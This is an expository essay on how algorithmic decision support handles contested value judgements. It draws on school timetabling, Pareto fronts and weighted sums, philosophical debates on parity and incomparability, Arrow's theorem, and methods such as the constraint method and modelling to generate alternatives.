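# Contested value judgements in decisions supported by algorithms

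## Decisions without an agreed answer and the tools that support them

Algorithmic decision support is the use of software to help people decide. Sometimes the software can find a correct answer, or come close to one, such as the shortest route between two addresses or the quantity of a spare part to keep in stock. Other decisions have no answer that everyone concerned would accept as correct, because they depend on contested value judgements. These are judgements about what matters, or how much, on which informed people disagree and which no further data would settle. A public body that divides donated kidneys among patients faces such a decision, and so does a patient choosing between two treatments with different side effects. Software can still calculate the possible options and their consequences, but it often returns several defensible options, and a person or a committee must choose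 among them.

### Facts and values in a school timetable

Setting the hours of a city's schools is one such decision. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe their work on the problem for Boston, which had 125 public schools. Districts save money by staggering opening times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Transport took more than a tenth of Boston's $1 billion schools budget. But staggering means that some students have to start early, and in Boston they were mostly teenagers. Over 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start no earlier than 8:30.

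Several of the questions here are factual. One is whether an early start harms teenagers. Bertsimas and colleagues cite research that links early starts to depression, traffic accidents and lower achievement, and attributes these problems to a shift in the body clock at puberty. Another is how many buses a timetable needs. Their algorithm found a timetable that would need 450, whereas the algorithm needed 530 with the existing hours. A third is who has to start early, and poorer high school students do so more often than others. Any of these answers may be wrong, but better evidence would correct it.

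Better evidence would not settle how much a teenager's sleep should count against a household's working day, or how much public money the district should spend to give families the school hours they want. In Boston, each extra point on a survey-based measure of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars, but that estimate does not show whether the improvement is worth the money. Families also wanted different things. At one elementary school that opened at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named that hour as their favourite, and the rest did not agree on a replacement.

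A rough test for separating the two kinds of question is whether the parties would still disagree if they all had the same complete data. The test is not easy to apply, because information also changes what people care about. According to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018), few Boston parents had thought about the link between high school hours and lost sleep before the district commissioned its algorithm. The newspaper still called the remaining disagreement "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could resolve.

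Bertsimas and colleagues are more hopeful. They report that people who disagree about their own school's hours often share broader goals. The district's consultation produced four: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special education students, and spending the transport savings in classrooms, all to be done equitably. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't settle how much each goal should count when two of them conflict. The method that Bertsimas and colleagues used requires a numerical weight for each goal, and they say these weights reflect the policymakers' priorities.

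### Structured and unstructured decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed. Programmed decisions are repetitive enough for an organisation to have worked out a definite procedure, while nonprogrammed decisions have "no cut-and-dried method". Simon wrote that a method may be lacking because the problem has not arisen before, because its structure is elusive or complex, or because it is so important that it deserves individual treatment, but he did not list disagreement over values as a reason.

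Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, renamed the two ends of Simon's distinction "structured" and "unstructured" so that the words would describe the problem rather than the computer. They also adopted his three phases of decision-making: intelligence (looking for conditions that call for a decision), design (inventing and analysing courses of action) and choice (selecting one). A decision is structured if explicit rules can carry out all three phases, semi-structured if they can carry out only one or two, and unstructured if they can carry out none.

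Stock control shows what a fully structured decision requires. When the stock of a part falls to a set level, the system automatically orders more, using a formula to set the quantity. The usual formula gives the order size Q that minimises the yearly cost KD/Q + hQ/2, where D is the yearly demand, K the fixed cost of placing an order and h the cost of keeping one unit for a year. Larger orders reduce the first term but increase the second, and the total is lowest at Q = √(2KD/h). Nobody needs to exercise judgement, because both terms are amounts of money and a dollar counts the same in each, whereas sleep, bus fares and family routines have no such common unit.

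Gorry and Morton argued that decisions move from unstructured to structured as understanding improves. Deciding when to reorder stock, for example, was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, until a formula came to do it better on average. Gorry and Morton listed the scheduling of jobs on factory machines as unstructured because good models for it did not yet exist, and they expected such decisions to keep becoming structured. That expectation is reasonable for decisions that lack only a good model. But they also mention cases where people are unsure which criterion to judge solutions by, and they treat this uncertainty as one more gap for analysis to fill. Analysis can sometimes fill it, since a firm may discover on reflection what it wanted all along. But when people know what they want and want different things, a better model does not supply the criterion, so somebody with authority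 has to impose one or the parties have to agree on it.

Their classification has had little testing. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, published in the information systems journal *MIS Quarterly*, responded to complaints that such frameworks lacked empirical support. Its laboratory study with business students supported the claim that different types of system need different information, but this is a separate question from whether rules can take over the choice phase. The terms are still useful as a description. In the sense that matters for contested values, a decision is unstructured when no procedure fixed in advance settles the goals, the options and the test of success.

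### Wicked problems and hard computations

Disputed criteria are central to the idea of a "wicked problem", where "wicked" means resistant to resolution rather than evil. The encyclopedia article *Wicked problem* traces the modern sense to a 1967 editorial by C. West Churchman, who adopted the term from Horst Rittel. Churchman told practitioners of operations research, which applies mathematical models to practical decisions, that they had a moral duty to inform managers where their solutions had failed to tame the problem. Rittel and Melvin Webber formally described wicked problems in 1973, contrasting them with "tame" problems, which people can solve.

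Wicked problems have no final formulation, no clear stopping rule and no single test of success, according to Hatipoğlu's summary of Rittel and Webber in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*. School planning has all three features. The formulation changes during the work. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, a proposal for drawing school zones, people discover and revise their goals as they see which maps are feasible. The search for a better plan has no natural end, and in practice stops when the money or time runs out. There is also no single test of success, since a timetable that saves the most buses may be a failure by the standard of the parents who have to live with it.

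Lacking an agreed answer is different from being hard to compute. Boston's school timetable was hard to compute, and The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) repeats the figure of 1 followed by 120 zeroes for the number of options the algorithm sorted through. Yet a very large problem can still be fairly tame. Once the school hours are fixed, routing the buses is a very large search, but few people dispute its goal of using fewer buses without lengthening rides. Bertsimas and colleagues report a solution with 530 buses, where manual planning had used 650.

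A problem can be small and still be wicked. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, use a reduced version of San Francisco's school timetable, with ten schools and three permitted start times. A computer could list all 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables, but the list would not show which one is best. Faster machines and better algorithms therefore make it easier to search the options, but not to decide what makes one better than another. Drossman and colleagues say that in practical work generally, solving a model is often easier than modelling the right problem.

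Hatipoğlu goes further and attributes wickedness "above all" to competing values. This is narrower than the full idea, which also covers problems whose parts are so connected that work on one causes trouble in another, but it identifies the part that calculation cannot settle. A wicked problem usually also contains tame ones, such as counting buses, which should not be called wicked and still need correct answers.

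### What the software returns

*Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament (Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2019), uses the term "algorithmic decision system" for algorithms that aim to support decisions. In the study, a system includes its code, its parameters, its context of use and, if it learns from examples, its training data, so the same formula with a different cut-off is in effect a different system. Human involvement ranges from a doctor who consults a program about a diagnosis to a metro that runs without a driver. An algorithmic decision system is thus software that computes predictions, scores, rankings or plans for use in a decision, whether or not a person makes the final choice.

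Castelluccia and Le Métayer sort these systems by purpose: adding to general knowledge, providing digital services, or controlling physical machines. Sorting them by output shows more clearly what is left for human judgement.

A prediction estimates a fact that nobody yet knows. COMPAS, a system used in some American jurisdictions, predicts from a questionnaire and other data whether a defendant will commit further crimes. A judge who reads the score must still decide how much risk justifies detention. A single recommendation names one course of action, such as the route a navigation service proposes. The user can accept or refuse it, but the program has already ranked the alternatives by some standard, such as time or cost. An option set presents several courses of action without ranking them. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* reports that researchers narrowed more than a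 septillion possible school timetables for San Francisco to thousands of "reasonable" ones. The researchers described the objectives as "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

These types of output overlap. Castelluccia and Le Métayer call the border between predictive and prescriptive systems fuzzy, and adding a threshold to a prediction does turn it into a recommendation. Hatipoğlu describes a British algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, where two-thirds of the high-risk referrals proved legitimate. Such a flag is formally a prediction, but in effect it selects the people who will have to prove their honesty. A set of options can also lean towards a recommendation. One of the Boston timetables that Bertsimas and colleagues display is labelled "Optimal", and the district chose that one, though the label may have been added after the choice.

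A tool's name does not show how much judgement it leaves to the user. In *Intelligent Advisory System for Supporting University Managers in Law*, ElAlfi and ElAlami (2009) present advisory systems as aids for situations with no single correct answer, in which the user keeps the final authority. Yet the system they built for Saudi universities handles decisions that are structured by Gorry and Morton's standard. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions under fixed regulations and then displays a decision, such as whether to admit a student.

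### Who chooses, and for whom

Three parties have a stake in any such system: the decision-maker, who is the person or body with authority to choose; the analyst, who builds or runs the tool; and the people affected, who live with the result. In Boston these were the School Committee, which voted on the policy; the researchers; and the families and staff of the schools. Castelluccia and Le Métayer draw a similar line between designers, users and affected persons, and add that one person can fill several of these roles. Authority identifies the decision-maker better than use does, because the user may be a clerk with no authority over the outcome. Gorry and Morton wrote about managers and analysts, who were to build the model together, with the manager as the main source of its content. That suits a firm arranging its own affairs, but it leaves out affected people, such as a child who must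 now catch an earlier bus.

A value choice is personal when the decision-maker is also the person affected. For example, a patient who decides whether a longer life is worth a harsher treatment answers to nobody else for the result. The choice is political when a body such as a parliament, school board or transplant committee decides on behalf of others, who may hold different values. Some cases fall between the two, as when parents choose a treatment for a young child.

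Drossman and colleagues' notation shows why the difference matters. They write S for the set of feasible timetables, where the only hard constraint is that each school gets exactly one start time, and U(s) for the value a decision-maker places on a timetable s. Preferences and objectives belong only to U. For a single person there is then a best answer, the timetable with the highest U(s), and a tool can help to find it even if that person could not write U down. In experiments where language models played the stakeholders, each with its own U, conversation with an optimisation program ended at the best timetable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a single exchange.

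Suppose two parents have functions U₁ and U₂. The timetable that is best for one may be poor for the other, and nothing in S determines whose function should count or how to combine them. In a political choice, "best" has no meaning until that question is answered, and people disagree about whether a correct answer exists for a tool to find.

### Informing and displacing

A tool informs judgement when it shows the options and their consequences, but displaces judgement when it determines, openly or not, how the options are ranked. Hatipoğlu wants algorithms limited to informing judgement wherever values compete, and doubts that a human reviewer at the end is enough of a safeguard, because the review may come too late if the system has already structured the options and defined the categories.

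Judgement without a tool can also be distorted. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that when a district changes school hours piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may gain the most, and that in Boston the schools with more disadvantaged students answered the survey at lower rates. Setting a criterion publicly and having a machine apply it to every school could be fairer than letting schools compete for influence. The Boston School Committee voted for something close to this in December 2017, when it resolved that future timetables should optimise a stated set of criteria. Such a vote lets an algorithm rank the timetables, but the decision to do so is made openly by a body that can be outvoted or replaced. An analyst who picks the same weights alone while getting the program to run has no comparable authority, and the families may never learn that anyone made a choice.

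Any tool of this kind therefore raises two questions: what value choice it leaves to the decision-maker, and whether it informs that choice or replaces it. Answering the first does not answer the second. For example, a committee may vote freely among five timetables after a cost limit in the program has removed the one most members would have preferred.

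## Why calculation leaves several valid options

Calculation can rule out some options before anyone has said how much each objective matters. Suppose a school district has five possible timetables and wants only to keep the yearly cost low and to disrupt as few families' routines as possible.

| Timetable | Cost ($ million) | Families disrupted (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 3 |
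| C | 16 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 5 |
| E | 15 | 2.5 |

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Timetable B costs $1 million less than D and disrupts 2,000 fewer families, so anyone who wants to minimize both cost and disruption has no reason to choose D. In technical terms, B dominates D. More generally, let f₁(x), …, fₘ(x) be the values of option x on m objectives, where smaller is better. Option x dominates option y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j. The Pareto front is the set of options that no available option dominates. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), which describes a chat interface for problems of this kind, gives the matching definition for objectives where larger is better and calls the options on the front "efficient".

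The front here consists of timetables A, B, E and C, and each step in that order disrupts fewer families but costs more. Ceyhan calls the combination of the lowest cost ($10 million) and the lowest disruption (1,000 families) the ideal point, and no timetable reaches it. Munda (2003), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)*, concludes more generally that nobody can optimise all the objectives at the same time, so decision-makers have to look for compromises. Dominance does not help them choose among the four timetables on the front.

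### What a weighted sum misses

A common way to choose one of the four options is to combine the objectives into a single score, w × cost + (1 − w) × disruption, where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and pick the timetable with the lowest score. The scores are 8 + 2w for A, 3 + 9w for B, 1 + 15w for C and 2.5 + 12.5w for E. C has the lowest score when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 5/7, and A when w is above 5/7.

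These weights are easier to understand as prices. Moving from A to B costs $2 million and spares 5,000 families, or $400 per family. Moving from B to C costs $4 million and spares 2,000 families, or $2,000 per family. So A suits a district that would pay less than $400 to spare one family, B suits one that would pay between $400 and $2,000, and C suits one that would pay more. An equal weighting, w = 1/2, sets the price at $1,000 per family, although it looks neutral. If the analyst had counted families singly instead of in thousands, the same weighting would have set the price at $1 million and selected C. Ceyhan gives this dependence on scales and units as one reason people find numerical weights hard to interpret.

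No weight gives E the lowest score, because E scores lower than B only when w is below 1/7 and lower than C only when w is above 3/5. On a graph of disruption against cost, E lies above the straight line from B to C. At E's cost of $15 million, the line is at 1,500 families, while E is at 2,500. A mixture of one quarter B and three quarters C would therefore do better than E at the same cost, but the district has to pick a single timetable and cannot use the mixture.

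An option on the front is "supported" if it has the best weighted sum for some set of positive weights, and "unsupported" otherwise. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025), which describes a software package for these problems, notes that some algorithms compute only supported options. This omission matters because an unsupported option such as E can be a sensible choice. A district with a budget of $15 million cannot afford C, and E is the least disruptive timetable it can afford. The district has no fixed price per family, so no weight represents its preference. If its analyst tried a hundred weights, E would never appear, and the analyst might conclude that there is no option between B and C.

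According to *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones when options are built from separate yes-or-no choices, as timetables are. Leaving them out may still lose little in practice. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested two standard families of problems and found that the supported options usually represent the whole front well. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) contains a proof that, with two objectives, for every option there is a supported option that is no worse on one objective and at most twice as bad on the other. In the timetable example the gap is much smaller, since C costs about 7 per cent more than E and disrupts fewer families. These results don't help a district that cannot find the extra $1 million, but other methods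 do find E, for instance by minimising disruption under a cost limit.

### A hidden price, or no price at all

Someone still has to choose among the four timetables. One explanation is that the decision-maker already has an exact trade-off but has not stated it. If a committee member would, on reflection, pay at most $1,500 to spare a family, then B is the right answer for that member, and a tool only has to elicit that price. Drossman and colleagues made this assumption in their school experiments by giving each simulated stakeholder a value function U.

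A second explanation is that the values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, doubts that this alone makes a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, yet the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes the same point about someone who loves bananas and hates apples. Explaining a hard choice requires the stronger claim that the options are incomparable. Tsoukiàs (2022), in *Methods and Tools for Public Policy Evaluation*, uses the relation "at least as good as" to distinguish incomparability from indifference. A decision-maker is indifferent between two options if each is at least as good as the other, and the options are incomparable if neither is.

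Chang's own explanation is that the options are "on a par". Most philosophers have held that if two things are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) proposed parity as a fourth relation, which holds between comparable things when none of these three does.

Her main evidence is the small-improvement argument, which *Hard Choices* illustrates with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. Whipped cream then improves the pie, but the improved pie still does not taste better than the sorbet. The original desserts cannot have been equally tasty, because then any improvement to one would have made it tastier than the other.

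The same steps apply to the timetables:

1. A committee member judges that neither B nor C is better overall.
2. C+, a version of C that costs $15.9 million instead of $16 million, is better than C.
3. The member judges that C+ is still not better than B.
4. If B and C were equally good, C+ would be better than B, since it is better than C. So B and C are not equally good.

Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgements. The argument counts against the idea that the member has an exact price of $2,000 and is at the tipping point. It is weaker against the version of the hidden-price explanation in which the member has a price but doesn't know it. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them now, or whether a week of severe pain is worse than a year of moderate headaches. The reply is persuasive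 for desserts, but a committee judging the disruption of other people's households has no such authority, and its difficulty may well come partly from ignorance.

The argument also does not show that B and C are on a par instead of incomparable. Chang defends that claim with a second argument, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, and improves the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Andersson (2015), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that this assumption about small steps already contains the conclusion, because any difference can be broken down into small steps. Chang answers that she relies on the assumption only in certain cases, and admits that she can do little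 more than urge readers to consider such cases for themselves.

### Is the comparison only vague?

Many philosophers accept the judgements in the small-improvement argument but deny that they reveal a new relation. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome compares "better than" with "redder than". Some purples are neither definitely redder than a given orange nor definitely not redder, because "redder" has no exact boundary. Each way of making the word exact is a "sharpening", and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

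For the timetables, a sharpening can be a price per family. Suppose the member's idea of a better timetable fits any price between $1,500 and $3,000. C is better than B at prices above $2,000, and C+ is better than B at prices above $1,950. Both thresholds lie inside the range, so neither C nor C+ is definitely better than B, and the member gives the answers that the small-improvement argument requires. Yet at every exact price, one timetable is better or the two are equal, so these answers don't require a fourth relation. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

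She calls her further objection "resolutional remainder". If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald, and nothing of substance remains to find out. But a committee that decides to price a family's routine at $2,500 has not settled whether the routine is worth $2,500. She has a point about contested choices, since the losing side in a school dispute does not believe that the vote merely settled how to use a word. Her objection is weaker as an argument against Broome, because a defender of the vagueness view can say that the remaining question feels substantial only because so much depends on the answer.

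Broome's own argument rests mainly on cases where someone chooses twice. He adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. On the first day the student could travel by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On the second day only a more dangerous route is open, and he goes. Neither choice looks wrong, but he has ended up taking the dangerous route, which is definitely worse than the safer one he turned down. If "better" is merely vague, Broome can explain what went wrong, because on every sharpening at least one of the two choices was a mistake. A school committee could end up worse off in the same way by keeping B when C+ is available and adopting C a year later. The first decision is justified only by a price of at most $1,950 and the second only by a price of at least $2,000, so no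 single price justifies both.

Chang denies that the student must have made a mistake. She thinks part of the point of hard cases is that a rational person may change direction and accept the losses. She also believes people can create new reasons by committing themselves, so a student who commits himself to his mother makes staying more valuable than it was. Broome accepts that this may happen but notes that commitments can be just as hard to weigh against one another.

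The dispute is unresolved. Broome once relied on a "collapsing principle", which says that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts that the principle has counterexamples, though he thinks they are contrived. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson 2017) defends the vagueness view without the principle, while *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) argues that vagueness and genuine incommensurability can coexist.

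Asking the user more questions would eventually produce one answer if the user has a definite but unstated rate for trading one objective against another. If the user's values are vague, incomparable or on a par, a program that keeps asking until it can compute a single rate will report more precision than those values have. It will also go wrong if it records "neither is better" as a tie. The definition of dominance needs care too. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". The two phrases mean the same for dollars, but they differ for an objective such as quality of life, on which two outcomes may be on a par. In those cases, using "not worse" leads to cycles, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

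### Best options and maximal options

A decision-maker can choose reasonably without settling any of this. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option. It is maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal, because it may be impossible to rank it against some of the others. If dominance is the only ranking available, A, B, C and E are all maximal and none is best.

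In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can prevent one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen insists that Ashraf reaches this conclusion through reasoning, not laziness. Ashraf can still rank some outcomes, such as judging that losing Nineveh would be less bad than losing the whole of Syria. He may reasonably prevent either attack, but it would be unreasonable to do something worse than both.

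Sen calls a gap in a ranking "assertive" if no further reasoning would close it, and "tentative" if more time or information might. Tentative gaps still matter when a decision is due. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. One probably was better, but choosing either would have been wiser than starving. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. A school board that must vote in December is in this position whether it is unsure about values or about practical matters such as buses.

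Maximality is a weak standard, though. In the example it rules out only D, leaving options that range from the cheapest timetable to the least disruptive. Each additional objective gives an option another way to avoid being dominated, so a problem with many objectives may have thousands of maximal options. Parents who ask why the board chose A over B are entitled to a better reason than that A is maximal, because B is maximal too.

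### When several people choose

So far the decision-maker has been one person or a like-minded committee. Munda distinguishes technical incommensurability, where experts describe the same option in different terms, from social incommensurability, where a society contains several legitimate sets of values. His study of Palermo's water supply dealt with the technical kind. The researchers compared plans for a severe four-year drought by their financial costs, hygienic risk, social discomfort and effect on river flow. Agreeing on these criteria gave engineers and economists a common language. But Munda warns that even a process open to everyone concerned depends on value judgements, such as whether all participants should count equally and whether a minority should have a veto.

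Voting does not always settle the matter, because it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three board members are considering timetables A, B and C. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A, and the third C-A-B, perhaps because the third member wants either a generous reform or a cheap one and dislikes the compromise. The first and third members prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each timetable therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

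With a cycle like this, the order of voting decides the result. If the board first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with C and A makes B the final winner. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore produce any of the three outcomes, and so can software that presents the options in pairs.

Cycles are not inevitable. If every member had a single price per family, nobody would rank B last among these three, because the weighted scores never put it there. Their preferences would then be "single-peaked", meaning that each member would have a favourite on the line from cheap to costly and would like the other options less the further they lay from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the favourite of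 the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are placed in order along the line.

The choice of voting rule can also change the winner when there is no cycle. In an example from Tsoukiàs, ten voters rank three options a-b-c, six rank them b-c-a and five rank them c-b-a. Option a wins if the rule counts only first choices, although 11 of the 21 voters rank it last. Option b wins if the rule compares options in pairs, because it beats a by 11 to 10 and c by 16 to 5.

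### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could do better. His theorem concerns rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
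- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends on how individuals rank x against y, and not on how they rank any third option.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

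Any tool that combines committee members' rankings into a group ranking must therefore break at least one condition, and the committee can ask which. Pairwise majority voting breaks social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count, which with three options gives two points for a first place and one for a second, breaks independence. Under the rankings in the cycle, each timetable gets three points. If the third member changes from C-A-B to C-B-A, the totals become A 2, B 4 and C 3, so C ranks above A instead of tying with it, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. A program with weights fixed by the analyst always produces a ranking, but it breaks weak Pareto because it can put B above C when every member prefers C.

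A group might also rank one option above another only when everyone agrees, and treat all other pairs as ties. This rule only partly satisfies social ordering, because A can tie with B and B with C while A still ranks above C. It works like dominance, with people in place of objectives, and may likewise leave many options to choose from. It also gives every member a veto. Allan Gibbard showed that any rule that weakens the ordering condition in this way but keeps Arrow's other conditions gives a veto to each member of some group.

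The theorem does not show that committees cannot make good decisions, or that every vote is arbitrary. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that the "will of the people" is incoherent, but others reply that a sensible procedure need not meet all five conditions. Arrow himself called the conditions value judgements. Unrestricted domain is an especially strong demand for a board whose members' views are largely known in advance. A committee may also need only to choose one acceptable option, not rank them all.

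Arrow also limited the rule to rankings, which carry no information about how strongly anyone feels. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later extended the framework to include strength of preference, and with enough of that information some rules avoid Arrow's impossibility result. A tool that collects scores from 0 to 100 can use such information, but only if someone decides that one member's 80 means as much as another's, which is a further value judgement.

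Discussion before the vote may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites proposals by David Miller, and by Christian List and John Dryzek, that deliberation can bring preferences closer to being single-peaked. It also cites empirical work by List and colleagues in 2013 that found this effect in some cases. It can be enough for members to see the options along the same line, for example from cheap and disruptive to costly and gentle, even if they still prefer different points on it.

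## How tools compute a set of options

The five timetables in the school example were given in advance, but a real tool has to find its options, usually among far more possibilities than a computer could list. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four reservoirs on the Nile, one in Ethiopia, two in Sudan and one in Egypt. A plan sets the release from each reservoir at the start of every month for 20 years, which makes 960 numbers. Egypt and Sudan want to avoid water shortages, Egypt and Ethiopia want hydroelectric power, and these aims conflict.

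Many tools compute a set of options before asking decision-makers how much each aim matters, or alternate between computing and asking. A program could instead ask the governments for their priorities first and then compute a single plan, but Osika and colleagues, who survey ways of helping people choose among computed options, give two reasons against this. The more complex a problem is, the less likely decision-makers are to be able to state their priorities in advance. Research on how preferences form also suggests that people often work out what they prefer only when they face a choice.

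### Capping all objectives but one

The constraint method minimises one objective and sets limits on the others. With two objectives, the program minimises f₂(x) subject to f₁(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the limit. Each value of ε gives one option, so solving the program repeatedly with different values produces a set of options.

For the school timetables, the program can minimise disruption while capping the cost:

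1. With a cap of $16 million, it finds C, which disrupts 1,000 families.
2. With a cap just below C's cost, at $15.9 million, it finds E, which disrupts 2,500.
3. With a cap just below E's cost, at $14.9 million, it finds B, which costs $12 million and disrupts 3,000.
4. With a cap of $11.9 million, it finds A.
5. With a cap of $9.9 million, no timetable qualifies, and the search ends.

These steps find the whole Pareto front, including E, which no weighted sum can find. D never appears, because any cap that allows D also allows B. Larger steps can miss options. An analyst who lowered the cap by $3 million at a time, from 16 to 13 to 10, would find C, B and A but miss E.

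Ties can also lead the program to return an inferior option. Suppose a sixth timetable, F, costs $14 million and disrupts 3,000 families, the same number as B. With a cap of $14.9 million, the program may return F although B is $2 million cheaper. The "augmented" constraint method prevents this by adding a very small multiple of the cost to the disruption figure before minimising it. If disruption is measured in thousands of families, cost in millions of dollars, and the multiple is 0.001, F scores 3.014 and B scores 3.012, so the program returns B.

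The method requires much more computation as objectives are added. Five objectives require four caps, and trying ten settings of each means solving 10,000 (10⁴) separate problems. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) consider explicit multi-objective optimisation poorly suited to more than two or three objectives, at least in energy planning, where many goals are unclear at the start.

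### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm improves a collection of options at once. To design school timetables, it might begin with 200 random ones and calculate the cost and disruption of each. It then sorts them into layers. The first layer holds the timetables that no other timetable in the collection dominates, the second holds those dominated only by timetables in the first, and so on.

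Timetables in the early layers are the most likely to become "parents". The program combines two parents by taking some schools' start times from one and the rest from the other, then changes a few at random. It pools the new timetables with the old, sorts them again and keeps the best 200. When it can keep only part of a layer, it usually keeps timetables that have few close neighbours in cost and disruption, so that the collection spreads along the front. It may repeat the cycle thousands of times.

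The program needs only the scores of each option, so it can work with a complicated simulation that has no convenient formula. A single run also produces many options. But the final collection holds only the best timetables that the search happened to reach. A timetable outside it may dominate some of them, and a second run may produce a different collection. A committee that receives such a set should not assume that a missing option is impossible.

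### Plans that cost slightly more than the cheapest

Both methods search for options that do well on the stated objectives, so an objective that nobody put into the model has no influence on what they find. Modelling to generate alternatives, or MGA, is a response to this problem. E. Downey Brill proposed the idea for public planning in 1979, and Joseph DeCarolis brought it to energy models in 2011. It has three steps:

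1. Find the cost of the cheapest plan, C*.
2. Choose a slack s, and admit every plan x with cost(x) ≤ (1 + s)C*.
3. Search among the admitted plans for one that differs as much as possible from those already found, and repeat.

In the simplest version, the third step minimises Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of technology i in the plan and wᵢ is a penalty that grows each time a plan uses that technology.

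Suppose a region needs ten units of generating capacity, and that wind costs $100 million per unit and solar $104 million. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs $1,000 million. A slack of 2 per cent raises the cost limit to $1,020 million. The program then penalises wind and replaces as much of it with solar as the limit allows. Each replacement costs an extra $4 million, so the additional $20 million pays for five, and the new plan is half wind and half solar.

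Large models show the same pattern. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies of European and American energy systems and found that a 2 per cent increase in cost allowed wind capacity to change by up to 47 per cent, and solar capacity by up to 68 per cent, of the total renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. Forecasts of equipment costs decades from now can easily be wrong by more than 2 per cent, so the cheapest plan in the model may not be the cheapest in practice. In the small example, a 5 per cent fall in the price of solar would make an all-solar plan the cheapest.

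MGA keeps these alternatives, although they all cost more than the cheapest plan, because the list of objectives is probably incomplete. A more expensive plan may be the best available once someone counts its effect on a landscape. *The optimal is not always the best* (De Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues) tested this with 260 carbon-neutral energy systems for Portugal, all within 10 per cent of the least cost. The search had aimed for variety and ignored wider environmental effects. When the researchers calculated those effects afterwards, some systems had impacts up to 50 per cent lower than the cheapest one. Systems with a greater mix of technologies could do more environmental harm, so variety within a plan does not improve it in every respect.

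MGA is mathematically close to the constraint method. Both cap the cost and minimise something else, but MGA minimises a sum of penalties that matters only because it pushes the search away from earlier plans. The penalties still have an economic meaning. Finke, Esser and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition*, show that each alternative is also the cheapest plan in a model with modified costs. The capped problem minimises Σwᵢxᵢ + μ(cost − cap), where μ is the amount by which an extra dollar of budget would reduce the penalty sum. Dividing by μ and dropping the constant leaves cost + Σ(wᵢ/μ)xᵢ, which is the original cost plus a charge of wᵢ/μ on each unit of technology i.

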